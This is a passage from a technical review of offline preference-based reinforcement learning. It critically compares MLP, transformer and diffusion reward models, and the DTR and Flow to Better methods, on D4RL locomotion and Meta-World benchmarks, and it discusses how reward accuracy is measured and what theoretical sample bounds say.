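| TD3BC | 72.6 | 63.6 | 78.3 | 73.6 |

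(The 79.2 is doubtful. The paper gives C-DPR exactly the same score and standard deviation on halfcheetah-medium-expert and hopper-medium-replay, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The printed average is 77.9.)

With CQL, C-DPR's lead over the MLP is about as large as with crowd labels, so human judgement can't be the reason. The MLP again scores 2 on hopper-medium-replay. With the other two algorithms, C-DPR is only one point ahead of the MLP, which is well within the differences between teams.

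DPR leads the MLP by almost 6 points with both IQL and TD3BC, but most of that lead comes from hopper-medium-replay. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks to 2 points with IQL and 1 with TD3BC. Still, with IQL, DPR scores higher than the MLP on all nine datasets, although most of the differences are small.

The scripted labels also reverse the ranking of the two diffusion rewards. Pang and colleagues conclude from the crowd labels that C-DPR is better than DPR and that the preference label is therefore a valuable input. But C-DPR leads DPR by at most about 2 points with crowd labels, and it trails by almost 5 with scripted labels under both IQL and TD3BC. The extra input may help with human labels and hurt with scripted ones, but these differences are too small to establish that.

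### How many comparisons does it need?

Pang and colleagues retrained both rewards on either 50 or 2 randomly chosen comparisons instead of all 2,000, and trained the agents with IQL. DPR's average fell from 78.7 with the full set to 76.9 with 50 and 64.8 with 2. The table gives some of the results for C-DPR.

| Dataset | 2 comparisons | 50 comparisons | 2,000 comparisons | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
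| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 58.9 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| hopper-medium | 74.8 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 32.8 | 89.6 | 86.1 | 97.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.8 | 112.4 | 112.0 | 111.7 |
| **Average of all nine** | 65.0 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 81.6 |

On hopper-medium-replay, C-DPR does as well with 50 comparisons as with 2,000, which would save a lot of labelling. The experiment did not include an MLP or transformer trained on the same 50, but Yuan and colleagues trained an MLP on 100 random comparisons from this dataset and got 42.8, less than half of C-DPR's score with 50. The result is promising and would take little effort to follow up, but it comes from only one dataset, where scores have varied widely between teams.

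C-DPR's average was 2 points higher with 50 comparisons than with all of them. Pang and colleagues suggest that vague labels in the full set may have misled the diffusion model. Chance explains a difference of that size at least as well.

The results with two comparisons are harder to interpret. A model can't learn much about what people want from two comparisons, which contain four segments of 200 steps and two judgements. The agents nevertheless average 65, only 7 points below those trained on an MLP reward with 2,000 comparisons. More labels clearly help on halfcheetah-medium-expert and hopper-medium-replay, but two are practically enough on walker2d-medium-expert.

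On hopper-medium, C-DPR scores 74.8 with two comparisons, while the MLP scores 53.8 with 2,000. C-DPR therefore leads on this dataset before it has learned much about the judges' preferences. Some other property of its reward must produce the lead, or IQL does well here with almost any reward of the right sign and scale. The paper doesn't test an agent trained on a constant positive reward, which would show how much of the score an agent can get without preference data.

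Pang and colleagues chose the number of noise levels using the benchmark scores of agents trained with IQL and TD3BC, while the baselines came from existing code. The diffusion rewards may therefore have had slightly more tuning for these tasks.

### Better than the task reward?

Pang and colleagues were surprised that agents trained on diffusion rewards sometimes scored higher than agents trained on the task reward. They suggest that the task reward may not support offline learning well. On hopper-medium this happened with all three algorithms:

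| Algorithm | DPR | C-DPR | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 73.1 | 70.4 | 59.1 |
| IQL | 74.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| TD3BC | 83.5 | 91.0 | 60.4 |

Across the nine locomotion datasets, agents trained on diffusion rewards outscored those trained on the task reward only with TD3BC, by 3 to 5 points. The scores aren't entirely comparable, because the task-reward averages equal those of Yuan and colleagues and so were probably copied from that benchmark instead of being rerun with five seeds.

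The normalised score measures task reward, so no learned reward can describe it more accurately than the task reward does. If an agent scores higher when trained on a learned reward, that reward was easier to learn from. This can be useful, for example if it gives the agent an earlier signal that it is about to fall, but it isn't evidence that the model captured the judges' preferences. With IQL, agents trained on C-DPR's reward also outscored those trained on the task reward on hopper-medium, even though C-DPR had learned from only two comparisons.

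### Are the agents just learning to stay upright?

DPR and C-DPR rewards are never negative, so they encourage agents to stay upright in Hopper and Walker2d, whatever the judges preferred. A learned reward that is negative at most steps instead encourages agents to fall immediately, since falling ends the episode and stops the negative rewards. An MLP reward whose zero point is arbitrary could easily have this effect.

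An additional experiment gives some support to this explanation. Pang and colleagues took the rewards fitted to the offline datasets and used them to train agents online with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for agents that can act in their environment. The results are apparently raw returns instead of normalised scores:

| Source of the comparisons | MLP | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
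| halfcheetah-medium | −258 ± 288 | −215 ± 7 | −126 ± 137 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −1,025 ± 699 | 942 ± 1,243 | 2,517 ± 1,623 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | −2,570 ± 1,311 | −184 ± 15 | −670 ± 350 |
| hopper-medium | 966 ± 72 | 1,666 ± 1,215 | 1,137 ± 293 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 241 ± 178 | 1,621 ± 856 | 2,297 ± 629 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 888 ± 156 | 2,725 ± 957 | 2,239 ± 456 |
| walker2d-medium | 94 ± 155 | 1,030 ± 29 | 1,364 ± 384 |
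| walker2d-medium-replay | 352 ± 147 | 1,016 ± 27 | 989 ± 152 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | −6 ± 0.5 | 987 ± 27 | 1,038 ± 230 |

Both diffusion rewards beat the MLP in all nine rows. But the Walker2d task reward gives 1 point for every step the robot stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still for a full episode scores about 1,000. DPR's three Walker2d returns are 1,030, 1,016 and 987, with very little spread, so the agents probably learned to stand and little else. The MLP's return of −6 on the last dataset is what we would expect if the robot fell over immediately. Returns alone can't confirm either behaviour, but videos of the agents would.

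HalfCheetah has no bonus for staying up and doesn't end an episode early. There, DPR's agents did little better than a random agent on two of the three datasets, and an MLP return of −2,570 means that the robot ran backwards. C-DPR's agents learned to run forwards with the medium-replay comparisons, but the spread of 1,623 suggests that only some runs succeeded. The agents trained on the task reward averaged only 1,819, with a spread of 1,012, on a task where D4RL's expert earns about 12,000. PPO was evidently far from a good policy under any reward, so this experiment is weak evidence about which reward is more accurate.

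The offline scores fit the same explanation fairly well. With crowd labels, C-DPR beats the MLP by 36 points on Hopper, 22 on Walker2d and 9 on HalfCheetah, averaged over the three algorithms. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode would score about 31, so the MLP's score of 2.3 with CQL on hopper-medium-replay means the robot fell almost at once.

Staying upright can't explain all of C-DPR's lead over the MLP. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where falling doesn't end the episode, C-DPR still wins by 35 points with CQL and 24 with TD3BC. Its lead on the other HalfCheetah datasets is small partly because the MLP already comes within 8 points of the task reward there, which leaves little room for improvement. Adding a constant to the MLP's rewards on Hopper and Walker2d would test whether staying upright explains C-DPR's lead on those tasks.

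### A stronger agent algorithm

If a better reward made a large difference, it should also help an algorithm designed for learned rewards. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual MLP reward in one such algorithm, DTR, with C-DPR. DTR, from *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, balances a transformer that models whole trajectories against step-by-step learning with TD3 to limit the harm from reward errors.

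The locomotion average rose from 81.5 to 82.5. C-DPR gained 7 to 8 points on halfcheetah-medium-expert, walker2d-medium and walker2d-medium-replay, but lost 5 on hopper-medium and 12 on hopper-medium-replay. The 12-point loss is about four times its standard error, so variation between seeds is unlikely to be the only cause.

DTR with its ordinary MLP reward matches the best C-DPR average in the main experiment, 81.2 with TD3BC. An MLP reward is thus good enough for an average above 80 when the agent's algorithm works well with it. With CQL and TD3BC, replacing the MLP reward makes a big difference, but so does replacing the algorithm with DTR. With DTR, switching to C-DPR adds one point.

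### Comparison with other published methods

Pang and colleagues also compare their rewards with four published methods on six of the nine locomotion datasets, leaving out the three medium ones. FTB (Flow to Better) uses a diffusion model to generate improved trajectories for the agent to imitate. DPPO and Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model, and the fourth method is Preference Transformer. The paper lists only individual scores, which give these averages:

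| Method | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|
| FTB | 86.7 |
| C-DPR with IQL | 86.5 |
| C-DPR with TD3BC | 84.5 |
| DPR with IQL | 83.6 |
| DPR with TD3BC | 82.9 |
| C-DPR with CQL | 81.7 |
| DPPO | 78.9 |
| Preference Transformer | 77.8 |
| DPR with CQL | 76.6 |
| IPL | 74.4 |

C-DPR with IQL and FTB are tied. C-DPR does better on walker2d-medium-replay (86.0 against 79.9), and FTB does better on hopper-medium-expert (110.0 against 102.6).

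The Preference Transformer scores on Hopper and Walker2d are copied from 2023 and come from models trained on 100 or 500 comparisons that Kim and colleagues labelled themselves. The scores for the other three methods also look copied, because they have fewer decimal places than the diffusion results and the IPL scores have no standard deviations. Pang and colleagues don't state which labels they used for DPR and C-DPR in this comparison, so the methods may have been trained on different labels and different numbers of them.

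The same combinations of reward, algorithm and dataset have different scores here than in the main experiment, so something changed between the two. With CQL on hopper-medium-expert, C-DPR drops from 106.2 to 74.2. With TD3BC on halfcheetah-medium-expert, it drops from 94.6 to 72.2, and its standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 13.5. If the labels were different, this is the only test of how well the diffusion rewards carry over to another set of human judgements, and they were less stable here than the main experiment suggests.

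The copied scores also make the transformer look worse. In the main experiment, where both reward models learned from the same crowd labels and the agents were trained with IQL, the transformer averages 82.1 on these six datasets and C-DPR averages 85.2. C-DPR's lead is about 3 points there and 9 points in the comparison with published methods.

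## Are the learned rewards more accurate, and do better scores show it?

Kim et al. and Pang et al. do not report how well their reward models predict new judgements or how closely the learned rewards follow the task reward. Their evidence for better rewards is mainly the scores of trained agents. This evidence is weak because agents can score well on many D4RL datasets even with a wrong reward. On robot-arm datasets designed to make the reward matter more, agents trained on a transformer reward did no better on average than those trained on an MLP reward.

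### Four meanings of accuracy

A claim that one reward model is more accurate than another can rest on four kinds of evidence:

- Held-out accuracy: the researcher sets aside some comparisons, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often it ranks the two segments as the judge did. Guessing gives 50%.
- Correlation with the task reward: the researcher compares learned and hand-written rewards on the same behaviour. A correlation of 1 means that the two lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.
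- Plots: the researcher draws the reward over a recording and checks whether it rises and falls at sensible moments.
- Agent scores: the researcher trains an agent on the reward and measures how well it does the task.

Kim and colleagues report plots and agent scores, along with their blind ratings of trained agents. Pang and colleagues report only agent scores.

Held-out accuracy is the most direct measure, and it takes little time to obtain. Kim and colleagues needed less than ten minutes to fit a reward model on AntMaze but about an hour to train an agent with IQL. However, they had too few labels to measure accuracy precisely. If a researcher sets aside 20 of 100 comparisons and the model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is 9 percentage points, too large to tell most models apart. With 2,000 comparisons per dataset, as in the benchmark of Yuan and colleagues, a researcher could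 set aside 200, and the standard error at 85% accuracy would be 2.5 points.

A fair test should use the rewards that the agent receives. Preference Transformer's weighted score can rank a pair of segments differently from the unweighted rewards its agent receives, and DPR has no segment score. For both models, one could add up the agent's rewards over each segment and check whether the preferred segment has the higher total. If Preference Transformer's weighted score predicts judgements better than this total, the difference would show how much information the agent loses.

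Even perfect held-out accuracy would leave credit assignment untested, because a model can rank segments correctly while crediting the wrong steps.

Correlation with the task reward can test single steps, but it has other problems. It lowers a model's score for learning anything that judges care about but the task reward omits, such as an even gait. It is also a poor measure when the task reward is sparse. Suppose an ant reaches the goal at the last step of a 100-step segment, so the task reward is 0 for 99 steps and then 1. A learned reward that rises steadily from 1 to 100 would guide an agent well, but its correlation with the task reward is only 0.17. Adding a constant to every learned reward also leaves the correlation unchanged, even though the constant can matter in tasks that end when the robot falls.

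### Two plotted segments

Kim and colleagues plot Preference Transformer's reward and importance weight over two segments from *antmaze-large-play*, one successful and one failed. In the successful segment, the reward rises as the ant gets closer to the goal, and the weight spikes when the ant turns right towards it. In the failed segment, the ant struggles to get out of a corner and then flips over. The reward is low throughout and falls further when the ant flips, while the weight spikes. They also made videos in which the colour of the frame's border shows the weight, and conclude that the rewards and weights agree with human intent.

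The curves match the instructions that the judges followed. But two segments are too few to show how often the reward behaves this way, and there are no curves from the MLP to compare them with. An MLP could produce similar curves, because position and orientation are part of the ant's current state. The MLP's agents scored lower on this dataset, which suggests that its curves would look worse, but plotting both models on the same randomly chosen segments would be better evidence.

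Because the agent never receives the weights, flipping costs it less than the spike in the weight would suggest.

### Good scores with wrong rewards

Agents can score well on D4RL even when their reward has nothing to do with the task. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2023 papers for this finding, one by Shin and colleagues and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Li, Misra and colleagues. Typical offline algorithms could still learn good policies when researchers replaced the reward with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward.

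The reason is that offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that the dataset doesn't contain. In locomotion, a fall ends the recording, so most of the recorded steps show a robot still on its feet. An agent that stays close to those steps will tend to stay on its feet too, whatever the reward. With IQL and a reward of zero everywhere, for example, all recorded actions look equally good and the policy imitates the dataset. If the dataset contains many good runs, imitation can give a good score.

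Pang and colleagues trained C-DPR on only two comparisons, too few to learn what the judges wanted. The results give a rough check of which datasets are sensitive to the reward. On five of the nine locomotion datasets, the resulting IQL agents scored within 8 points of agents trained on the task reward, or beat them. These five are the medium datasets for all three robots, plus *halfcheetah-medium-replay* and *walker2d-medium-expert*. On the other four, they scored 18 to 65 points lower than agents trained on the task reward.

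The table splits the IQL results with crowd labels this way. The MLP, the transformer and the second C-DPR column used all 2,000 comparisons.

| Datasets | C-DPR, 2 comparisons | MLP | Transformer | C-DPR | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five less sensitive | 68.2 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| Four more sensitive | 61.1 | 83.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 | 95.4 |

C-DPR leads the MLP by 8 points on the less sensitive datasets and by 5 on the more sensitive ones. If its advantage came from a better model of the judges' preferences, one would expect the opposite. On the less sensitive datasets, C-DPR with two comparisons even beats the MLP with 2,000 by almost 5 points, and better knowledge of the judges can hardly explain that. (The split depends on C-DPR's own scores, so it flatters the first column of the first row a little, but the gap between the two groups of datasets is wide.)

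C-DPR's 5-point lead over the MLP on the other four datasets is better evidence that its rewards are more accurate. Most of that lead comes from *hopper-medium-expert*, where the MLP scored 82 in this experiment but 94 in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. With their MLP scores on all four datasets, C-DPR's lead shrinks to just under 4 points. The transformer's 2-point lead over the MLP on these datasets is too small to be meaningful.

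### Datasets on which the reward matters

Because of this problem, Choi and colleagues built new datasets from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the DeepMind Control Suite. Their medium-replay datasets contain data recorded during an online agent's training, and their medium-expert datasets contain runs of an expert policy with added noise. A script labelled each pair by comparing the total true rewards, and marked close totals as ties. They then used IQL to train agents on the rewards from each model.

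The table gives success rates on the Meta-World medium-replay datasets with 500 comparisons, averaged over six seeds. LiRE is Choi and colleagues' own method, which gets its comparisons from ranked lists of segments.

| Task | MLP | Transformer | LiRE | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 9.6 | 22.9 | 67.2 | 88.3 |
| box-close | 10.3 | 0.3 | 51.5 | 93.4 |
| dial-turn | 50.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
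| sweep | 79.8 | 43.1 | 77.5 | 98.3 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 0.1 | 0.9 | 79.1 | 56.3 |
| sweep-into | 24.8 | 20.5 | 49.1 | 78.8 |
| drawer-open | 98.1 | 88.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| lever-pull | 50.5 | 82.4 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
| **Average** | 40.4 | 40.9 | 74.8 | 86.1 |

The reward clearly matters here. On average, agents trained on the MLP reward succeed less than half as often as those trained on the task reward, whereas the gap between the two was only about 9 points with IQL on D4RL locomotion. The exception is drawer-open, where agents do well with every reward in the table.

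Preference Transformer and the MLP are tied on average but do well on different tasks. The transformer is 32 points ahead on lever-pull and 37 points behind on sweep. With 1,000 comparisons, the MLP's average rises to 43.8 and the transformer's falls to 38.7, mostly because the transformer drops to 29 on sweep while the MLP reaches 91. On the medium-expert datasets for three tasks, with 500 comparisons, the MLP averages 21 and the transformer 20, compared with 72 for the task reward.

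Choi and colleagues found that the MLP's success rate on box-close, sweep-into and button-press-topdown-wall never rose above 50%, even with 2,000 comparisons. They also tried Preference Transformer as the reward model within LiRE, but it did not reliably help. They suspect that it overfits to the sequence of past steps.

These results count against the claim that a transformer gives a more accurate reward in general. They don't show whether it models human judgement better, because the labels came from a script, and scripted labels satisfy the MLP's assumptions. Gao and colleagues also used scripted labels on Meta-World and found that the transformer did worse than the MLP. Pang and colleagues tested the diffusion rewards only on D4RL, so it is unclear whether DPR or C-DPR would do better on datasets like these.

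### Equally good predictions, different agents

Success rates on the new datasets still depend on more than the learned reward's accuracy. On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE's agents succeed 79% of the time, compared with 56% for agents trained on the task reward, which produced the labels. Like the diffusion rewards that outscored the task reward, LiRE's reward must be easier to learn from.

Another result shows how an agent can improve without any improvement in the predicted preferences. The usual Bradley-Terry formula passes each segment's total through an exponential. Choi and colleagues also tried using the totals directly, which requires them to be positive:

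$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R(A)}{R(A) + R(B)}.$$

With the exponential, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Without it, totals of 7.39 ($e^2$) and 2.72 ($e^1$) give the same probability. The two formulas can therefore express the same predictions, and both rank the segments in the same order. But without the exponential, high totals are more spread out, so a very good segment stands out more from a fairly good one.

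This change alone raised the success rate of agents trained on an MLP reward with 500 ordinary comparisons:

| Task | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 9.6 | 36.9 |
| box-close | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| dial-turn | 50.2 | 77.3 |
| lever-pull | 50.5 | 70.2 |

Scores on three of the four tasks improve by 20 to 27 points. In practice, the two models may not make exactly the same predictions, because each total is still a sum of bounded step rewards and a network may fit one kind of total more easily than the other. Measuring held-out accuracy would show how much of the gain comes from better predictions. The gains are as large as many of the differences between reward architectures, so a transformer or diffusion model could score differently from an MLP just because it spreads out its rewards differently.

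Choi and colleagues also directly measured the correlation between learned and true rewards, which neither main paper did. For box-close, they plotted the learned total reward of each 25-step segment against its true total, for LiRE and for an MLP trained on ordinary comparisons. They report a higher correlation for LiRE, and agents trained with LiRE also succeeded more often. But the models were trained on the same segments, so the plots only measure fit to the training data. The plots also cover only one task and don't include the transformer.

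### Does a positive reward keep the robot upright?

Part of the diffusion models' advantage on Hopper and Walker2d may come from their rewards being positive, which encourages agents to stay upright, rather than from accuracy. This is an inference from the formulas, and Pang and colleagues don't test it.

Even with scripted labels, an MLP doesn't learn the right sign for the reward. The task reward for these robots includes a bonus for each step they stay on their feet, but two 200-step segments both include the full bonus, so it cancels when the script compares their totals.

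HalfCheetah provides a test, since falling doesn't end its episodes. The table shows by how many points DPR beats the MLP, averaged over the three datasets for each robot:

| Robot | All three algorithms, crowd labels | All three algorithms, scripted labels | IQL, crowd labels | IQL, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hopper | 37 | 29 | 14 | 13 |
| Walker2d | 19 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

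Hopper fits the hypothesis well, since DPR's lead there is much larger than on HalfCheetah with both kinds of label, as one would expect if the cause were unrelated to what the judges preferred. Walker2d is harder to explain, because DPR's lead almost disappears with scripted labels even though its rewards are just as positive. The MLP's zero point may have happened to be favourable in those runs, but the hypothesis isn't very convincing if it relies on chance to explain a third of the data.

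The steady lead on Hopper with IQL is also less consistent across datasets than it looks. With crowd labels it comes from *hopper-medium* and *hopper-medium-expert*, and with scripted labels it comes almost entirely from *hopper-medium-replay*.

D4RL agents can do well even with negated rewards, which is another reason for doubt. If pessimism keeps an offline agent close to the recorded steps, the agent may stay upright even when its reward favours falling. The reward's sign should matter more for an online agent, which can try any behaviour the reward favours. This agrees with the online experiment, in which DPR's Walker2d agents probably learned little more than to stand.

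The hypothesis also depends on how the rewards are processed before the agent receives them. Dividing the rewards by a positive number keeps them positive, but subtracting their mean makes many of them negative. Pang and colleagues don't state in their paper whether they shift the rewards before training the agent, and they refer to the code of Yuan and colleagues for the training details.

Kim and colleagues do print a formula for rescaling:

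$$r' = T_{\max} \times \frac{\hat r - G_{\max}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode and $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ are the total learned rewards of the best and worst recorded trajectories. This looks like a mistake, because it subtracts the total of a whole trajectory from the reward of a single step. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, the best trajectory has a total of 500 and the worst has a total of 100. A step with a reward of 0.5 then becomes −1,248.75, and one with a reward of 0.6 becomes −1,248.5. All steps would look almost equally terrible, and the agent would gain most by ending the episode at once.

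Without the subtraction, the two steps would get 1.25 and 1.5, which is a sensible scale. The code probably omits the subtraction, since Preference Transformer's agents scored about as well in locomotion as agents trained on the task reward. These scores aren't proof, though, because D4RL agents can score well even with the wrong reward.

A direct test would be to subtract a constant from DPR's rewards so that their mean is zero, then retrain the agents on Hopper and Walker2d. If the scores dropped, the positive sign would explain at least part of DPR's lead.

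### A small error can ruin a policy

A reward model can predict nearly all comparisons correctly and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose one recorded step in a thousand is a worthless lunge, and the model gives lunges the highest reward but scores every other step correctly. In random pairs of 10-step segments, 98% contain no lunge, so the model ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly. But an agent that maximises this reward will lunge whenever it can.

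The error is common in the agent's behaviour even though it is rare in the data. Held-out comparisons from the same recordings can't reveal the damage, because they contain as few lunges as the training data. An offline algorithm reduces the risk by staying close to recorded actions, but the recordings do contain some lunges, so pessimism about actions missing from the data may not be enough.

### What theory guarantees

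Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that comparisons of whole trajectories can be enough to learn a good policy offline, under certain assumptions:

- Every trajectory has $H$ steps, and each step has a true reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the current state and action (and on the time step).
- Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, using the plain sum of these true rewards.
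- The class of reward models contains the true reward, and the class of value functions is rich enough to represent the values that the algorithm needs.
- The recordings cover the best policy. The measure of coverage, $C$, is the largest ratio between how often the best policy reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the recordings do. If the best policy always takes an action that appears in 1% of the recordings at that step, $C$ is at least 100.

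Write $J$ for a policy's expected total reward, $\pi^*$ for the best policy, $\hat\pi$ for the learned one and $n$ for the number of comparisons. Leaving out lower-order terms, the result is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le K H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $K$ stands for logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the preference model. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many comparisons. Keeping the gap the same for trajectories twice as long takes 16 times as many, if $K$ and $C$ stay the same.

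Part of this difficulty comes from having only one label per trajectory. For labels that give a noisy total reward instead of a preference, Ren and Xie show that any algorithm may need a number of trajectories proportional to $H^4$. An earlier lower bound, for when every step's reward is known, was proportional to $H^3$. Ren and Xie's hard example is a chain with one state at each time step and two actions, so the difficulty comes from adding $H$ rewards into a single number, not from exploring or predicting what happens next.

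The guarantee is much too weak to explain the results on existing datasets. The gap can never exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only when $n$ is greater than $K^2 H^2 C$. Even with $K$ and $C$ equal to 1, trajectories of 200 steps would need more than 40,000 comparisons, while Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 per dataset. $K$ may also be large for long trajectories, because when two totals differ by a lot, the judge almost always picks the better one and the label reveals little about the size of the difference. However, the bound covers the worst case, and rewards for real robots are usually smoother than in that case.

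The algorithm also differs from the usual pipeline, which fits one reward model and then treats its output as the truth. Ren and Xie fit the reward and the value function together, and repeat this for each new version of the policy. Among the rewards that explain the labels well, their algorithm favours one that scores the current policy low relative to the recorded behaviour. If the labels can't show whether step $x$ or step $y$ earned a preference, a policy that performs only $y$ is judged by a reward that credits $x$, so it can't benefit from an unsupported guess that $y$ deserved the credit.

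Neither main method satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Preference Transformer ranks segments by a weighted average of rewards that depend on history, and DPR classifies single steps instead of comparing totals. The theorem also assumes a fixed episode length, which lets Ren and Xie ignore the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so the zero point matters for an agent on those tasks.

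They also show that the sum in the second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that each step either succeeds or fails, a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and the goal is to maximise the chance that it succeeds. Any offline algorithm may then need a number of labelled trajectories that grows like $2^H$, even if $C$ is at most 2 and the outcome of every action is certain.

For example, if a task offers two actions at each step, only one of them right, and the recorded actions are chosen at random, each right action appears in half of the recordings, so single steps are covered very well. But with 20 steps, only about one recording in a million contains all the right actions, and every other recording gets the same failure label. A judge who rejects any clip with a fall applies a similar rule. This does little harm for a walking robot, since most recorded clips contain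 no fall and a fall is easy to see in the robot's state. A long assembly task, where one mistake spoils the result and few recordings succeed, is closer to the 20-step example.

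## What happens when transformers and diffusion models produce the behaviour itself?

Agents score somewhat higher in most experiments where a transformer or diffusion model produces the behaviour instead of scoring it. With human labels, two such methods average 77 and 83 on locomotion, while IQL agents trained on an MLP reward average 72 to 73 with crowd labels. Most of these methods still fit some kind of scorer to the comparisons, so the improvement rarely comes from removing the reward model. They use the scorer more cautiously, for example to rank whole trajectories, so a wrong reward for a single step should do less harm.

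The models serve either as policies, which choose the next action, or as planners, which generate a whole stretch of behaviour for the agent to carry out or imitate.

### Copying the trajectories with the highest return

The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, treats control as sequence prediction. For each step, its input lists the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the recording. The network learns to predict the recorded actions and doesn't need Q-values. To use it as a policy, one enters a high return-to-go, and it outputs the kind of action that preceded high returns in the data.

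When the labels are preferences, the returns have to come from a learned reward, with all its errors. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu and colleagues argue that a Decision Transformer is less sensitive to these errors than Q-learning. Their example has two starting states (1 and 2), two intermediate states (3 and 4) and two final states (5 and 6). The dataset contains four routes, and a fifth is possible:

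| Route | In the data? | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | Yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | Yes | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | Yes | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | No | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The largest error is in the step from 4 to 5, which gets a reward of 3 instead of 2. The learned reward still ranks all four labelled pairs in the example correctly, so its accuracy on those labels would not reveal the errors.

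A Q-learning agent in state 1 joins the first step of one recording to the second step of another. It estimates a return of 4.5 but gets 3. A Decision Transformer chooses only between the two complete routes recorded from state 1 and takes the better one, which is worth 4. This restriction to recorded routes is a handicap when a joined route really is better, as it often is in AntMaze.

Tu and colleagues' own method, DTR, combines the two approaches. A Decision Transformer serves as the policy, and a Q-function learns from the learned rewards alongside it. The policy minimises

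$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} - \lambda\, Q,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$ is mainly the error in predicting the recorded actions and $Q$ is the Q-value of the policy's own actions. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to copy and only later shifts towards actions with higher Q-values. To act, the agent enters five target returns, from half to twice the highest return in the dataset. It gets five candidate actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

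DTR still has a reward model, an ensemble of MLPs, which Tu and colleagues chose because they found it more stable than a transformer reward model. Errors in the learned reward affect both the target returns and the Q-values, but the copying term limits how far these errors can move the policy away from recorded behaviour.

The main experiments used the crowd labels of Yuan and colleagues. All the agents in this table learned from preference-based rewards:

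| Policy | Locomotion | Adroit |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Existing Decision Transformer with Q-values (QT) | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

On locomotion, the plain Decision Transformer does worse than IQL, so copying good trajectories is not enough alone. DTR's average fell to 79.6 when $\lambda$ stayed constant, and to 80.3 without a step that rescales each MLP's rewards before averaging them. Both losses are modest but larger than the full method's standard deviation of 1.2. Pang and colleagues got 81.5 from DTR when they tested C-DPR in it, so the locomotion result seems to replicate.

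On Adroit, nearly 90% of DTR's lead over IQL comes from the door and hammer tasks, not from the pen task, which usually has the most influence on the average. DTR's door and hammer scores are still low, at most 33. The main experiments don't include AntMaze, where a preference for recorded routes should hurt performance most.

### Turning worse trajectories into better ones

*Flow to Better* (FTB; Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to improve trajectories, then trains a policy to imitate the results. FTB first uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a scorer to the comparisons. The scorer gives each complete trajectory one number. FTB then scores the entire unlabelled dataset and sorts the trajectories into blocks of increasing quality, usually 20 for locomotion.

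The diffusion model trains on pairs of trajectories from neighbouring blocks, so a few labels produce a very large number of training pairs, all with a similar gap in quality. The model receives the worse trajectory as an extra input and learns to remove noise from the better one. After training, it can start from pure noise and generate a trajectory about one block better than the one it receives.

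In a small invented example, a robot has six recorded runs of three steps each, and the scorer adds up the forward speeds.

| Block | Runs (speed at each step) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3) | 6 and 7 |
| 3 | (3, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 4) | 9 and 10 |

This gives eight training pairs, four from block 1 to block 2 and four from block 2 to block 3. The better run in a pair is on average one unit faster at each step, so the model learns to speed up a run by about that much.

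FTB then selects the best recorded runs, here the top three, and improves them over one or more rounds. The number of rounds is the number of blocks that separate the worst selected run from the top block. The worst run here is in block 2, so there is one round:

| Recorded run | Score | Generated run | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 4) | 10 | (4, 2, 4) | 10 | Rejected |
| (3, 3, 3) | 9 | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | Accepted |
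| (2, 2, 3) | 7 | (3, 3, 4) | 10 | Accepted |

On D4RL, FTB accepts a generated run only if it scores more than 5% higher than the run it came from. In this example, FTB pools the recorded and generated runs and keeps the best three, which are (4, 4, 4) and two copies of (3, 3, 4). A small MLP policy then learns to imitate them. In the real locomotion experiments, Zhang and colleagues selected 300 runs instead of three.

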